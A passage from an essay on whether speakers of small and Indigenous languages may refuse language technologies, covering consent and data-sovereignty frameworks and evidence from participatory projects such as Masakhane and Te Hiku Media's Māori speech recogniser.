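The argument for oversight is most likely to fail over the time it takes from speakers. If a language has five elderly speakers, an hour they spend marking machine output is an hour they can't spend teaching. If nobody checks the system, the developer has to release it anyway or hold it back. Lane Schwartz, a computational linguist at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, takes a strict line on research with Indigenous peoples. Schwartz (2022), in *Primum Non Nocere* (Latin for "first, do no harm"), writes that "it is better to not engage than to cause harm". Applied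 literally to products, this rule would forbid every translation system, since all of them make mistakes, and most medicine, since drugs have side effects. Doctors prescribe those drugs because patients know the risk and accept it, and Schwartz also wants the field to adopt the principle of autonomy from medical ethics. A workable version of the rule would let speakers decide whether to accept the risk of a system's remaining errors.

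The argument from harm supports a duty to have speakers check a system, but not a right for them to refuse one they have found good enough. The Mapuche leaders who wrote to Bill Gates would have objected to Windows in Mapudungun even if speakers of every variety had approved its wording, because their complaint was about who had made the agreement.

Counting more things as harm could justify a veto. *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (Bird, 2020) takes a broader view of harm, arguing that treating Indigenous languages as data alienates their speakers and may repeat the causes of language loss. An accurate system could do this as easily as a faulty one. But these claims about effects need evidence. Bird points out that technologists don't systematically test whether their tools improve a language's chances of survival, and nobody has systematically tested whether the tools worsen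 them. Until somebody does, these broader harms are a reason for caution in particular places but are too uncertain to support a general veto.

### The argument from self-determination

In 2019, UNESCO hosted the Language Technologies for All conference in Paris. The call for participation included a warning that languages without such technologies would be "less and less used". Lorna Williams, of the Lil'wat First Nation in British Columbia, told an audience of 300 that the task was to work out how to speak, teach and maintain Indigenous languages from Indigenous people's own point of view. In 2017, at a government event in Australia, Callum Clayton-Dixon, a young Anaiwan man, won applause for saying that people revive a language by reconnecting with one another and with their country, and that an app doesn't revive it.

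Bird tells both stories to support a claim about who decides. Combined with Schwartz's paper, the argument is:

1. A people has a right to self-determination, which includes pursuing its own cultural development.
2. A language is part of its people's shared culture.
3. A system that outsiders build in that language affects what becomes of it.
4. So the people may decide whether outsiders build it, and on what terms.

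The right to self-determination comes from Article 3 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Schwartz adds that each Indigenous community is a sovereign political body, and derives four obligations for researchers from this. They must learn the history of colonisation and the community's own ways of knowing. They must produce something the community has asked for. They must build a relationship with its governing bodies before the project starts and report to them afterwards. They must also do no harm.

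Schwartz compares a community's governing body to a research funding agency, such as the US National Science Foundation. This comparison supports something weaker than a veto, because an agency can stop paying a scientist but can't forbid work that someone else funds. Schwartz also says that researchers must accept these bodies' rightful authority over their communities' languages and data. That authority amounts to a veto, and it depends on the claim of sovereignty.

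Sovereignty covers only some under-resourced languages. Article 3 concerns Indigenous peoples, many of whom have councils that can give or withhold permission. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in several countries, and no body could plausibly refuse a product on behalf of all of them. Slovenia, like any state, can regulate software through its parliament. Lombard speakers have neither a state nor a recognised council of their own.

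The weakest part of the argument is the step from saying that outsiders affect a language to saying that its speakers may stop them. Outsiders often affect languages without needing permission, for example by publishing a grammar, learning to speak the language badly or setting a novel where it is spoken. A veto needs some further justification. The outsiders may be taking something that belongs to the speakers, such as recordings, or claiming to act in their name. Or they may be so powerful that the speakers can no longer develop the language in their own way.

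In *AI Won't Protect Endangered Languages* (The Dial, 2024), Ross Perlin, who co-directs the Endangered Language Alliance in New York, describes how that last condition could arise. No single body controls English, which has more than a billion second-language speakers, and Perlin thinks it belongs less and less to anyone in particular. Seke has about 700 speakers from five villages in northern Nepal, whose dialects may differ as much as British and American English. It has no dictionary or agreed writing system, and nothing online except an archive that Perlin has been making with speakers. If a company released a Seke chatbot, its spellings and choice of dialect could become the standard by default, because no schools or publishers would be producing an alternative. Perlin fears that a flattening similar to the one English went through over centuries could happen to Seke overnight.

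On this reasoning, a people's claim to refuse is stronger the smaller its language and the larger the outsider. Speakers of a village language would have this claim even if they have never called themselves Indigenous, while speakers of a large national language would have very little claim.

### Consent and data frameworks

Indigenous organisations and the United Nations have turned self-determination into practical rules, four of which come up most often in disputes over language technology.

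| Framework | Origin | What a developer should do | Force in law against a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, prior and informed consent | United Nations practice, and the 2007 Declaration | Ask before starting, without pressure and with full information, and accept a no | None directly, because the Declaration isn't a treaty and addresses states |
| OCAP | First Nations in Canada, 1998 | Leave ownership, control, access and possession of data with the First Nation it concerns | Only where a contract, a funder's conditions or a law adopts it |
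| CARE | Global Indigenous Data Alliance, 2019 | Work for collective benefit, respect Indigenous authority to control data, and act responsibly and ethically | The same as OCAP |
| Kaitiakitanga licence | Te Hiku Media, New Zealand | Get permission for each use, and return the benefits to the people the data came from | Binds whoever accepts data under it |

The Declaration ties consent to particular acts, such as relocating a people, taking its cultural property, passing laws that affect it or approving projects on its land. Article 13 protects a people's right to use, develop and pass on its language, and Article 31 protects its control over cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. Neither article requires a company to get consent before selling software in the language. Extending consent that far is a reasonable reading of the Declaration's purpose but goes beyond its text.

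OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Ownership means a First Nation collectively owns information about itself, as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage of a project, from the research question to the destruction of files. Access means the First Nation can see its data wherever somebody else keeps it. Possession means physically holding the data, which is the practical safeguard for the other three principles, since an outside organisation that runs the server can break its promises. The principles are a response to the Canadian federal government's long history of misusing data to watch and exploit Indigenous communities, according to *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (2026), a BetaKit report on a July conference in Montreal. Participants there presented tools, including one for schoolteachers, that run inside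 the community and send nothing outside its network.

The CARE principles were a response to an older set, FAIR, under which scientists make data findable, accessible, interoperable (usable across different systems) and reusable. A corpus could meet every FAIR standard while its speakers gained nothing from it and had no say in it. CARE also covers who benefits and who decides.

*Kaitiakitanga* is a Māori word for guardianship. Te Hiku Media, the broadcaster that refused to sell its Māori recordings, uses its Kaitiakitanga licence to say that it looks after them for the people who made them and doesn't own them as a company owns stock. As a contract, the licence can bind developers who take data from Te Hiku, but not those who find Māori speech elsewhere. Markl, Hall-Lew and Lai (2024), in *Language Technologies as if People Mattered*, point out that OpenAI probably didn't use Te Hiku's collection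 to train Whisper. If so, even a better-drafted licence couldn't have stopped Whisper.

Ordinary law applies to companies more often, but it protects the wrong things for this purpose. Copyright covers a recording or a text and belongs to whoever made or acquired it, so in the Lakota dispute it favoured the outside organisation that had recorded the elders. European law lets copyright holders reserve their works from commercial data mining, but this doesn't help speakers who hold no copyright. European data protection law covers the voice of an identifiable living person, but generally not the voices of the dead, which a Kanien'kéha community asked researchers to leave out.

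A 2021 Canadian law commits the federal government to bringing its laws into line with the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. In the United States, the law review article *A New Age Indigenous Instrument* (2022) recommends Indigenous data sovereignty as a framework for using data justly, but no general federal law requires companies to follow it. A tribe can exercise authority on its own land, so the Standing Rock council could banish the Lakota Language Consortium from the reservation, but it could not stop the group from selling books elsewhere.

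In practice, a community can enforce a refusal mainly when it holds something the developer needs. Te Hiku could turn companies down because it had the transcribed recordings. A community whose Bible readings and radio programmes are already online has the same moral claim but much less power to enforce it.

### The argument from knowledge

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term epistemic injustice for wronging people in their capacity as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives somebody's word too little weight out of prejudice. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make their experience understood because the concepts everybody uses leave no place for it. Critics of language technology have applied the idea roughly as follows:

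1. Speakers know things about their language, and about what they use it for, that outsiders don't.
2. It wrongs people to disregard such knowledge out of prejudice, or to use methods that leave no place for it.
3. Developers who choose a system's purpose, data and tests without speakers do this.
4. So they wrong the speakers, even if the system turns out well.

Bird describes a speech scientist who asked a linguist for recordings of a language with translations. The scientist didn't want the linguist's transcriptions, dictionary or list of sounds, and had no plans to talk to speakers. Researchers call this a zero-resource scenario. It is defensible as a laboratory exercise, because it tests what a machine can learn without help, and an infant learns a first language in a similar way. It becomes objectionable when researchers present it as a way to serve people they could have asked. Bird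 notes that nearly every language already has a word list and some documented relatives, and may have living speakers and linguists who know it.

The tests of Meta's synthetic voices are better evidence of unequal treatment, since Meta required raters to know the language being tested only when it was English. This was probably because raters were hard to find, not out of contempt, so it is probably not testimonial injustice, a term Fricker reserves for cases of prejudice. It could still be hermeneutical injustice, which does not require ill will. Bella, Helm and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity*, define language modelling bias as uneven performance across languages under similar test conditions, and trace it partly to ways of working that disregard communities' needs.

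A multilingual dictionary that starts from English has slots for "brother" and "sister". The Māori word *tuakana* means an older sibling of the same sex, so a man's *tuakana* is his older brother and a woman's is her older sister. A Māori speaker hired to fill the English slots could do so accurately and still have nowhere to record this distinction. To record it, the speaker would need a say in the dictionary's design.

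The argument from knowledge therefore supports a stronger requirement than the argument from harm, because a final check comes too late to change the design. It is also a reason not to treat speakers only as suppliers of data. Fricker distinguishes an informant, who tells others what they want to know, from a mere source of information, such as a tree whose rings reveal its age. A person who reads prompts into a phone and never hears about the project again is closer to a source of information than to an informant.

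Speakers also know what a language is for. Bird learned from people in Arnhem Land that *kunwok* was about passing on knowledge. A developer who only asked them to mark translations right or wrong wouldn't have learned this.

The argument from epistemic injustice doesn't give speakers a veto. A juror who gets a fair hearing and loses the vote hasn't suffered an epistemic injustice. Similarly, a developer could listen to a community's reasons for refusing, understand them and build the system anyway. If that is wrong, it is because the community had the authority to refuse, which only the argument from self-determination can establish.

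### Whether anyone can own a language

Critics of a right to refuse can argue that a language is very unlike property. Nobody alive made it, one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else, and people learn French without permission from France. Owners can exclude others, so a council that owned a language could presumably forbid its own members to write in it. The boundaries between languages are also unclear. Perlin reports that many linguists doubt whether countable, neatly defined languages exist at all, and Markl and colleagues describe languages as more porous than people assume, partly because so many speakers mix them. Australian Kriol, for example, has replaced many Aboriginal word forms with English-like ones but has changed the older meanings less, so it is hard to say whose permission a developer of a Kriol recogniser would need.

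Some arguments for preserving a language imply that people who don't speak it also have an interest in it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis surveys the usual arguments in *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them* (2026), including that each language is one of humanity's cultural treasures and that each is scientific evidence of what human language can be. Davis thinks the treasure argument loses force because languages change anyway, and few people mourn the English of Chaucer. The scientific argument is stronger, but it justifies careful recording and analysis more than a public chatbot.

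These points defeat the claim that a community may forbid all use of its language, but not narrower claims. The Māori idea of guardianship involves duties to look after something and doesn't depend on a theory of ownership. Recordings, unlike languages, have identifiable makers and clear boundaries, and a voice belongs to somebody. A community can also object when a company falsely implies that it has the community's endorsement, as a family can object to a biography falsely described as authorised.

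### Ladefoged, Dorian and the speakers who give a language up

Leaders may also refuse what individual speakers want. A dispute between linguists in the 1990s over language preservation raised the same problem. *Endangered Languages* (Hale, Krauss and colleagues, 1992) drew attention to how many languages were disappearing and urged linguists to help communities keep them.

The phonetician Peter Ladefoged answered in the same journal later that year. He thought linguists should report the facts and leave the choice to speakers, who often didn't want what linguists wanted for them. NYU League of Linguistics' *Discussion Group 2* (2025) summarises two of his examples. In Tanzania, some people saw tribal languages as a threat to national unity. Among the Toda of southern India, younger people accepted that joining modern India meant the decline of their language. Ladefoged also described a speaker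 of Dahalo, a dying language of Kenya, who smiled as he said that his sons spoke only Swahili. The man was proud that they had been to school, and Ladefoged asked what right a linguist had to call him wrong.

Nancy Dorian, who had spent decades studying the decline of Gaelic in Scottish Highland fishing villages, replied in 1993 that linguists can't stay neutral, since any work on a threatened language has political effects. The parents' view also isn't final, because the children and grandchildren of people who gave up a language often wish somebody had taught it to them.

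The Chicago linguist Salikoko Mufwene later took Ladefoged's side on the main point. In *Language Endangerment*, he argues that the literature dwells on what people lose when they change languages and neglects what they gain or hope to gain. Many Native Americans took up English because they needed it for work, and speaking two languages became a burden when only one brought in money. He also cites Dorian's own later account of the Scottish fishermen, who gave up Gaelic because of economic pressure rather than a loss of pride in it.

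Economic pressure can be a reason to respect a choice to give up a language, or to doubt that the choice was free. In the 2010 comments on Language on the Move's *The ethics of saving endangered languages*, the linguist Peter Austin challenged another reader to name a real case of people giving up their language voluntarily. Ingrid Piller, also a linguist, gave the example of Dutch and German migrants to Australia after the Second World War, who weren't escaping punishment for speaking their languages. A child whose school beat pupils for speaking Lakota was in a different position.

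Ladefoged's principle that outsiders shouldn't override what speakers want counts against forcing preservation on people. It counts equally against building a chatbot for people who have declined it, even if the engineer believes it will save their language. Bird, who is on the other side of the debate, also accepts that Indigenous people may abandon their languages if they choose. The principle protects individuals too. If a Mapuche teenager wants to text in Mapudungun, a letter from seven leaders isn't a reason for her to stop, and it isn't much of a reason for an engineer to refuse her a keyboard.

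Dorian's reply adds the interests of people who can't yet choose. A council that accepts or refuses a speech recogniser decides partly for the community's grandchildren. A later generation can usually reverse a refusal, but it can't recall recordings or models that thousands of strangers have downloaded. This favours refusal when a council is unsure. The exception is a language with only a few elderly speakers, since nobody can record them after they die. Such a community can record its elders now, keep the recordings and let the grandchildren decide whether to release them.

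### When a community disagrees about who may refuse

Nobody can respect a community's decision without knowing who makes it. Bird warns that no community speaks with a single voice, and that newcomers can unknowingly align themselves with one clan or gatekeeper. Schwartz proposes going to the governing body, which works best where members elect that body and accept its authority over cultural matters. In Chile, Microsoft dealt with a state agency for Indigenous affairs that many Mapuche leaders rejected.

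Control by local leaders can also serve the leaders' own interests. Migge (2020), in *Researching endangered languages*, recounts the experience of Darren Ranco, a Native American anthropologist who wanted to study his own community. He and the community cared about how "local elites" process information and control other members' access to it, among other subjects. His discipline treated this as a side project and pushed him towards collecting new data on his friends and family. A data framework that gives authority to "the community" may in practice give it to these elites.

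This objection limits the right to refuse, but it doesn't give the developer the right to decide for the speakers. If two families dispute the title to a field, a stranger doesn't gain the right to plough it. A developer facing a divided community can still work with those who agree, use only what they contribute, state which dialect and spelling the system follows, and avoid claiming to represent everyone. Those who refuse can keep their own recordings out, but they can't reasonably demand that others do the same unless members hold the material in common, as with a ceremonial song.

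### What delay costs

One objection to requiring speakers' consent is that it delays help for people who need it now, such as someone with a hospital appointment next week and no interpreter. Building relationships with speakers can take years, and, as Keren and colleagues argued, leaving a language out is also a decision. Neglect is a more common problem than intrusion in academic research. Schwartz examined 9,602 abstracts from the field's main conferences and journals between 2013 and 2021. Eleven mentioned an Indigenous language of North America, two an Indigenous language of Australia, and none an Indigenous language of South America. If consent makes such work slower, researchers may return to English.

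Some speakers feel the lack of technology strongly. Oxlaj Kumez, who speaks the Mayan language Kaqchikel, asked why he should teach it to his children when he couldn't find it on the internet or television. Thomas Yim, a Stanford student, quotes him at the start of *Technology's Dual Role in Language Marginalization and Revitalization*.

How much harm a delay does depends on whether people would use the tool. Yim compares two apps that name the object in a photograph. Google's Woolaroo covers many small languages, but Chance Coughenour, who helped to create it, told Yim that people used it less than he had hoped. Kupu, which is only for Māori, had 177,000 downloads, and its makers added a desktop version after teachers asked for one. Yim attributes the difference to how closely each app fits its users, though Māori also has more learners than most of Woolaroo's languages.

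It is also uncertain whether a language will die for lack of technology. Mufwene points out that Latin, Sanskrit and Hittite had rich written literatures and still died out as everyday languages, while African American English and many creoles survive despite low prestige because people keep using them with family and friends. On this view, people's jobs and the people they spend time with determine which language they speak. Mufwene was writing about books and schools before children had smartphones, so the comparison may understate how strongly devices that work only in English draw children to English.

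The objection is strongest in emergencies and public services. A hospital patient has an individual right to understand the doctor, and no council could reasonably veto an interpreter. The same goes for a translated flood warning, whether a person or a machine produces it. Urgent need can override a refusal here, provided the system uses no restricted material and somebody has checked it as well as time allows. A company that has had years to ask permission and is launching a general-purpose chatbot can't claim this exception.

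### What open data has done for small languages

Openness has had real benefits. According to Markl and colleagues, Te Hiku trained its own Māori speech recogniser on top of open-source architectures. Public data also lets outsiders find mistakes. Volunteers working with Kreutzer and colleagues could read samples from 205 web collections because anybody could download them. If a council or a company restricts access to a corpus, a speaker who suspects that it is full of errors can't check.

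Part of this objection disappears once code, which is the engineers' own work, is treated separately from recordings of an elder's stories, which are somebody else's. Google publishes the code for the Woolaroo app, but the communities that supply words keep legal ownership of them and can withdraw them at any time. Yim proposes that developers get consent for each new use and let anyone from the language community see and remove the data. The Miami Tribe of Oklahoma removed proper names from its dictionary before publishing it, to protect privacy.

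The rest of the objection is valid. Withdrawing a word from an app's list is easy, but nobody can reliably remove one speaker's contribution from a large trained model without training it again, so a right of removal means little once a company has used the recordings. Communities that want to preserve that right have to keep the recordings out of such models, and so may have to do without the best systems. Speakers who disagree with the body that holds the data also need a way to inspect the data. OCAP's principle of access partly provides this, but it belongs to the First Nation as a whole and may not help a member who is in dispute with its leaders.

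### How far a refusal reaches

The strength of a refusal depends on what the community is refusing.

| What the community refuses | Strength of its claim | What could outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of its members' recordings, voices or restricted texts | Strong, however accurate the system | Little, apart from a speaker's own wish to share something personal |
| A product that claims its endorsement or sets an official standard | Strong where members accept the body that refuses | Serious disagreement about who speaks for the community |
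| An outsider's system that draws only on text people published for general use | Moderate for a very small language, weak for a large one | Urgent need, or demand from many speakers |
| Any use of the language, including by its own members | Very weak | Members' freedom to use their language as they like |

Microsoft's Mapudungun project falls mostly in the second row, because of its official alphabet, and Meta's synthetic voices fall in the first. Whisper is harder to place. If its Māori recordings came from broadcasts that speakers or their stations would have withheld, speakers have strong grounds to refuse. If the recordings came from people who had put their speech online for anyone to reuse, those grounds are much weaker. Markl and colleagues note that OpenAI gave no detailed description of the data, so Māori speakers can't tell which case applies.

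## Do systems built with speakers turn out better?

Advocates say that tools become more accurate and useful when speakers help build them. Much of the practical case for involving speakers depends on this claim, though a community's right to refuse a system doesn't depend on how well the system works. Radiya-Dixit (2024), in *Local AI Research Groups are Preserving Non-English Languages in the Digital Age*, presents groups such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat as models for other developers. Some of these projects have published enough detail to show what speakers contributed, but few have compared their system with one built without speakers.

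### Masakhane's translation models

In 2018, African institutions accounted for five of the 2,695 affiliations at the field's five main conferences. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Masakhane network tried to change this by having speakers help set the aims and do the work, as well as supply data. A translation system needs people who write in the language, translate it, choose the training text, build the model and judge the output. English and French have all of these people, but most African languages lack some of them, and the others rarely know one another, so an engineer whose training data pairs sentences with the wrong translations has nobody to ask.

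Masakhane offered free tutorials, and within a year it had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. Thirty-three of them trained translation models for languages they picked themselves, mostly from English into African languages, and published 46 models with scores that others could try to improve on. The test sentences and most of the training text came from JW300, a collection of translations made for missionary work.

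Eleven volunteers then checked how well the models translated other subjects, using a COVID-19 survey and some TED talks. They corrected 707 translations in ten days, often consulting family or friends. The scores below are BLEU scores, from 0 to 100. For the survey and the talks, BLEU compares the model's output with the volunteer's corrected version, so a translation that needed no changes would score 100.

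| Language | Training sentences | Religious text (automatic) | COVID-19 survey (corrected by speakers) | TED talks (corrected by speakers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 | – |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.3 | – | 7.9 |
| Hausa | 333,845 | 41.1 | 27.0 | 20.4 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
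| Shona | 712,455 | 30.8 | 31.3 | – |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.9 | – | 60.5 |

The Dendi model looked mediocre on religious text, but the volunteer had to rewrite almost everything it produced for the survey. Nekoto and colleagues conclude that the religious text overstated quality for every language except Yoruba. Their figures are less uniform, since Shona scored about the same on the survey and Swahili scored higher on the talks. Scores against corrected output tend to be inflated because the person correcting starts from the model's wording, so drops in score are more informative than rises.

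The volunteers also found causes of errors that a score couldn't reveal. The Igbo model mixed dialects, so the evaluator had to choose one before correcting anything. But two volunteers who corrected the same Hausa output agreed only moderately on which sentences needed the most work (a rank correlation of 0.56).

These results are good evidence that speakers find problems that don't show up in a standard score. They are much weaker evidence on whether participation produced better models. Nekoto and colleagues describe the project as an experiment, but they judge its success by the number and variety of participants, languages and publications. Few of the languages had an earlier system to compare against, and a company with no African staff could have trained similar models on the same religious text.

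Participants found text that a company would probably have missed. A translator in South Africa's parliament helped an engineer get parliamentary translations that were public in principle but hidden behind internal tools. In Namibia, a participant worked with Damara speakers to collect phrases about clothing, songs and prayers.

By 2025, Masakhane had more than 3,000 members on Slack, according to *The African Languages Lab*, a paper from a separate group. The network and its members have produced many of the standard tests for African languages. MasakhaNER tests whether a program can pick out names of people and places in 10 languages, AfriSenti tests whether it can detect positive and negative opinions in 14, and IrokoBench tests reasoning, mathematics and question answering in 17. These tests make it easier to see when any system fails, including those of large companies. Masakhane also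 works with Lelapa AI, a company that sells transcription and analysis in Afrikaans, isiZulu and Sesotho.

### The Māori speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that refused to sell its recordings, offers a more detailed case because its language specialists work alongside its engineers. Lee, in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, describes how its speech recogniser began. In 2013, elders agreed that Te Hiku should put its archive online, and it built its own platform because the big ones required it to sign over certain rights. The archive held about 1,000 hours of native speech, some from people born in the late nineteenth century. Transcribing it by hand was too slow, so in 2016 Te Hiku turned to speech recognition.

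Staff explained the aim to elders, who came to the station to read phrases aloud. The engineers needed many more voices, so Te Hiku ran a public campaign under its Kaitiakitanga licence. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, which gave about 300 hours of speech with matching text.

Lee reports 92 per cent accuracy for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English, but does not name the test behind either figure. Lee was writing for Nvidia, which makes the chips and software Te Hiku uses.

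In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Te Hiku researchers (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues) explain how they measure quality. They first examined FLEURS, a public speech test that companies commonly use. It consists of recordings of people reading sentences from FLORES, the translation test in which speakers of other languages had found so many mistakes. Duncan and colleagues marked the Māori portion as they would a student's work. The translator had described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, which means physically or emotionally heavy. There were only four readers, two of whom had poor pronunciation, and some misread sentences. The text mentioned Māori people four times, always in reference to their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago.

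They then built their own test, Te Taumata, from interviews, broadcasts and community meetings.

| | FLEURS (Māori) | Te Taumata |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 4 | 37 |
| Different sentences | 421 | 4,588 |
| Different words | 2,033 | 6,402 |
| Type of speech | Translated Wikipedia text, read aloud | Mostly conversation, with many one- or two-word replies |

Te Taumata includes four people born before 1930, who learned Māori largely without English in the home. The community most wanted the recogniser to handle the way these speakers talk, so Te Hiku accepted slightly worse results on younger and bilingual speakers to get better results on this group. Developers of a general system have no reason to make that choice. Whether the recogniser got better therefore depends partly on who decides what it is for.

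As the recogniser improved on the older speakers, it got steadily worse on FLEURS, which Duncan and colleagues see as further evidence that FLEURS is a poor test. The Jinghpaw translation model followed a similar pattern, doing better on real dialogue after its FLORES+ score fell. But Te Taumata isn't neutral either, because Te Hiku drew the test and much of the training speech from the same archive, which gives its own recogniser an advantage. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the test also leans towards the speech of the far north.

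Te Hiku also ran OpenAI's Whisper and a Meta model on Te Taumata, but it keeps the test private to protect the community's control over its recordings, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Public figures for general systems come from FLEURS. ElevenLabs, which sells speech software, reports that on the Māori portion Whisper Large v3 got 36.5 per cent of words wrong, Google's Gemini Flash 2 got 42.3 per cent wrong, and its own Scribe got 15.6 per cent wrong. All three models are now old. Te Hiku's 92 per cent can't fairly be compared with these figures because the tests differ so much. The gap between Scribe and Whisper is also a reason not to credit speakers with every large improvement over Whisper.

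*Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) tested Whisper on interviews containing English, Cantonese, Taishanese and Māori. The best version got 12.1 per cent of words wrong, which was good enough for a first draft, according to the study. But some versions did badly at detecting and transcribing the passages that weren't in English, and because the 12.1 per cent figure covers all the languages together, it could hide weak results in Māori.

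### An error that the error rate missed

The clearest evidence from Te Hiku is an update to its speech recogniser. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, explain that the recogniser tended to drop words when the speaker changed. Language specialists compiled an hour of radio news with frequent changes of speaker. Engineers tested each version on it, then trained the recogniser on recordings that joined different speakers together. The new version mostly solved the problem and got fewer words wrong overall.

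But when the specialists read its output, they found nonsense. Many people in the far north pronounce *wh* as *h*, so they say *hakarongo* for *whakarongo*, "to listen". The spelling keeps the *wh*, and earlier versions had always written it. The new version wrote *whakamua*, "forward", as *haka mua*, a meaningless combination of a word for performing or dancing and a word for the front.

Te Hiku held back the release. The team suspected that the 930 hours of English it had added to the training data had led the program to always write an *h* sound as *h*. Engineers added about 90 hours from the public campaign, which included many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between languages. This fixed the spelling, and the overall error rate fell again.

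The same version also confused *ko* and *kua*, which mark tense at the start of a sentence, but the specialists wouldn't have delayed the release over this because either could be grammatical there.

An engineer who checked only the average error rate would have released a program that garbled the dialect of the people it was for. In this case, listening to the specialists also improved accuracy by the engineers' own measure. Leoni and colleagues work for Te Hiku and describe a single update, but their account of the sequence is specific enough to be persuasive. It shows that a speaker's check can catch problems even when the error rate is falling.

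### Hula sentences and Inari Saami articles

Te Hiku has a radio archive and a staff, which most small communities lack. About 10,000 people speak Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea's Central Province. In a WhatsApp group about the language, members wondered whether AI could speed up Bible translation. One of them, who had a technical background but wasn't a web developer, used AI coding tools to build a site where others could translate English sentences into Hula. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes the result.

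An administrator uploads English sentences, and members translate them in writing or add a recording. Four reviewers, who also run the WhatsApp group, check whether each translation is clear, culturally appropriate and consistent with others. They return doubtful ones with comments. Members in towns pay into a fund that gives translators, most of them in the village, 0.10 kina (two or three US cents) a sentence. The technology has cost under $20 in total.

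So far, 77 translators have produced 12,124 sentence pairs. They finished the first 2,000 in two weeks and another 1,500 in three days. Reviewers approved 91 per cent of sentences after one translation and nearly all the rest after two.

Those figures are impressive, especially for the money, but the approval rate is weak evidence of quality. The reviewers and translators belong to the same WhatsApp group, the sentences are short (typically eight words), and no outside speaker has rated a sample without knowing the reviewers' verdicts. The sentences were translated from English, so the corpus may carry over English subjects and phrasing, as many company test sets do. Olewale and colleagues haven't yet trained a translation or speech model on the data, so its effect on such models is unknown.

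Olewale and colleagues also propose a five-level scale for how much control a community has. At level 1, outsiders consult the community but run everything. At level 5, where they place Vavanagi, the community starts the project, designs it, does the daily work and governs the data. The scale helps distinguish the very different arrangements that papers call "community-based", but it measures control, and a level 5 project could still produce poor data. For evidence on quality, they cite research from the Pacific, where community-led documentation can yield larger and better collections than visits by linguists. That research compares ways of gathering material, not finished systems.

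Inari Saami, an Indigenous language of northern Finland with about 500 speakers, has a Wikipedia edition that people can already read. Zinna (2025), in *How do you save a language from extinction?*, reports that the edition opened in 2020 and had grown to 6,050 articles. Fabrizio Brecciaroli, who leads the work, is an Italian translator who learned the language as an adult, partly through a five-year online course. Greenlandic has about a hundred times as many speakers, but almost none of them wrote for its Wikipedia edition, which failed. The number of speakers evidently matters less than whether fluent people do the writing.

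Software could have swamped the Inari Saami edition too, since the University of Tartu in Estonia has released a translation program that covers the language. The edition's fluent editors are the obvious explanation for why that hasn't happened so far, but Zinna counts the articles without reviewing their accuracy, and doesn't say whether a second speaker reads each one. An article count can mean little, as the bot-written Cebuano edition shows. The Inari Saami edition also grew out of decades of other work. In 1986, only four children spoke the language. Since then, campaigners have opened nurseries that use only Inari Saami, trained adults to speak and teach it, and started a daily newspaper, which Brecciaroli edits. A Wikipedia in a language without such institutions might stall even with fluent editors.

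### Separating speakers from money and data

Te Hiku's word error rate on its own test fell from 27 per cent in early versions to 10 per cent in 2024. Over the same period, its training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and its engineers adopted a newer type of model. More data and better software would improve almost any recogniser, so we can't tell from the fall how much speakers' judgement contributed.

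Te Hiku also had support that many projects never get. It won seven years of state science funding from 2020 and gained access to the archive of RNZ, the public broadcaster. According to 1619 Education's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), Te Hiku bought a powerful computer for AI at half price. A newer Māori synthetic voice relied on donated web hosting and a year of donated computing power, as Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports.

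Some of these advantages may result from involving speakers. People read phrases for Te Hiku because it was a Māori organisation that promised to protect the recordings, and a foreign company might have gathered far fewer. If so, controlling for data in the comparison would also remove much of what involvement achieves. A community choosing how to run a project can reasonably count the extra recordings as a benefit, but a company that plans to hire reviewers after collecting its data elsewhere can't expect the same gain.

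The closest thing to a direct comparison is Te Hiku's experiment with Whisper. Mahelona and colleagues trained OpenAI's model further on speech recordings that Te Hiku looks after. The error rate fell significantly, and the transcripts became more faithful to what people had said. Te Hiku said it wouldn't use the resulting model in a product because it objected to how OpenAI had obtained its data. The experiment didn't test whether the same number of hours gathered another way would have helped as much. Whisper had already trained on more than three times as much Māori audio as Te Hiku's first recogniser, so a shortage of hours probably wasn't the only problem. The improvement may have come from the quality of the extra recordings or how closely they matched the test.

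Large gains over a weak starting point are even harder to interpret. *The African Languages Lab* reports that its data raised translation scores by an average of 15 BLEU points across 31 languages. Volunteers contributed some of that data through an app, where others voted on each translation. But the team also used large web collections, including CCAligned, in which Kreutzer's volunteers had found many unusable lines. The starting model had never been explicitly trained on any of the languages, so almost any reasonable text would have produced a gain.

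A fairer test would train two copies of one model, one on text by native speakers and the other on machine translations of the same length and on the same subjects. Speakers would then judge the output of both without knowing which copy produced it. A second pair could be trained on the same web text, with and without a speaker's corrections, to measure the effect of checking alone. Both versions in each comparison would need the same budget, including the speakers' pay. The Jinghpaw experiment came close to the first design, but it had no copy trained on machine translations.

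Even good comparisons would cover only the projects people hear about, and a community that tries to build a recogniser and gives up after six months seldom publishes a paper. Most of the technologists surveyed about language documentation had made tools that nobody had yet used for it. If participatory projects fail nearly as often, the successes described here make them look much more effective than they are.

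### Claims of benefit in 100 papers

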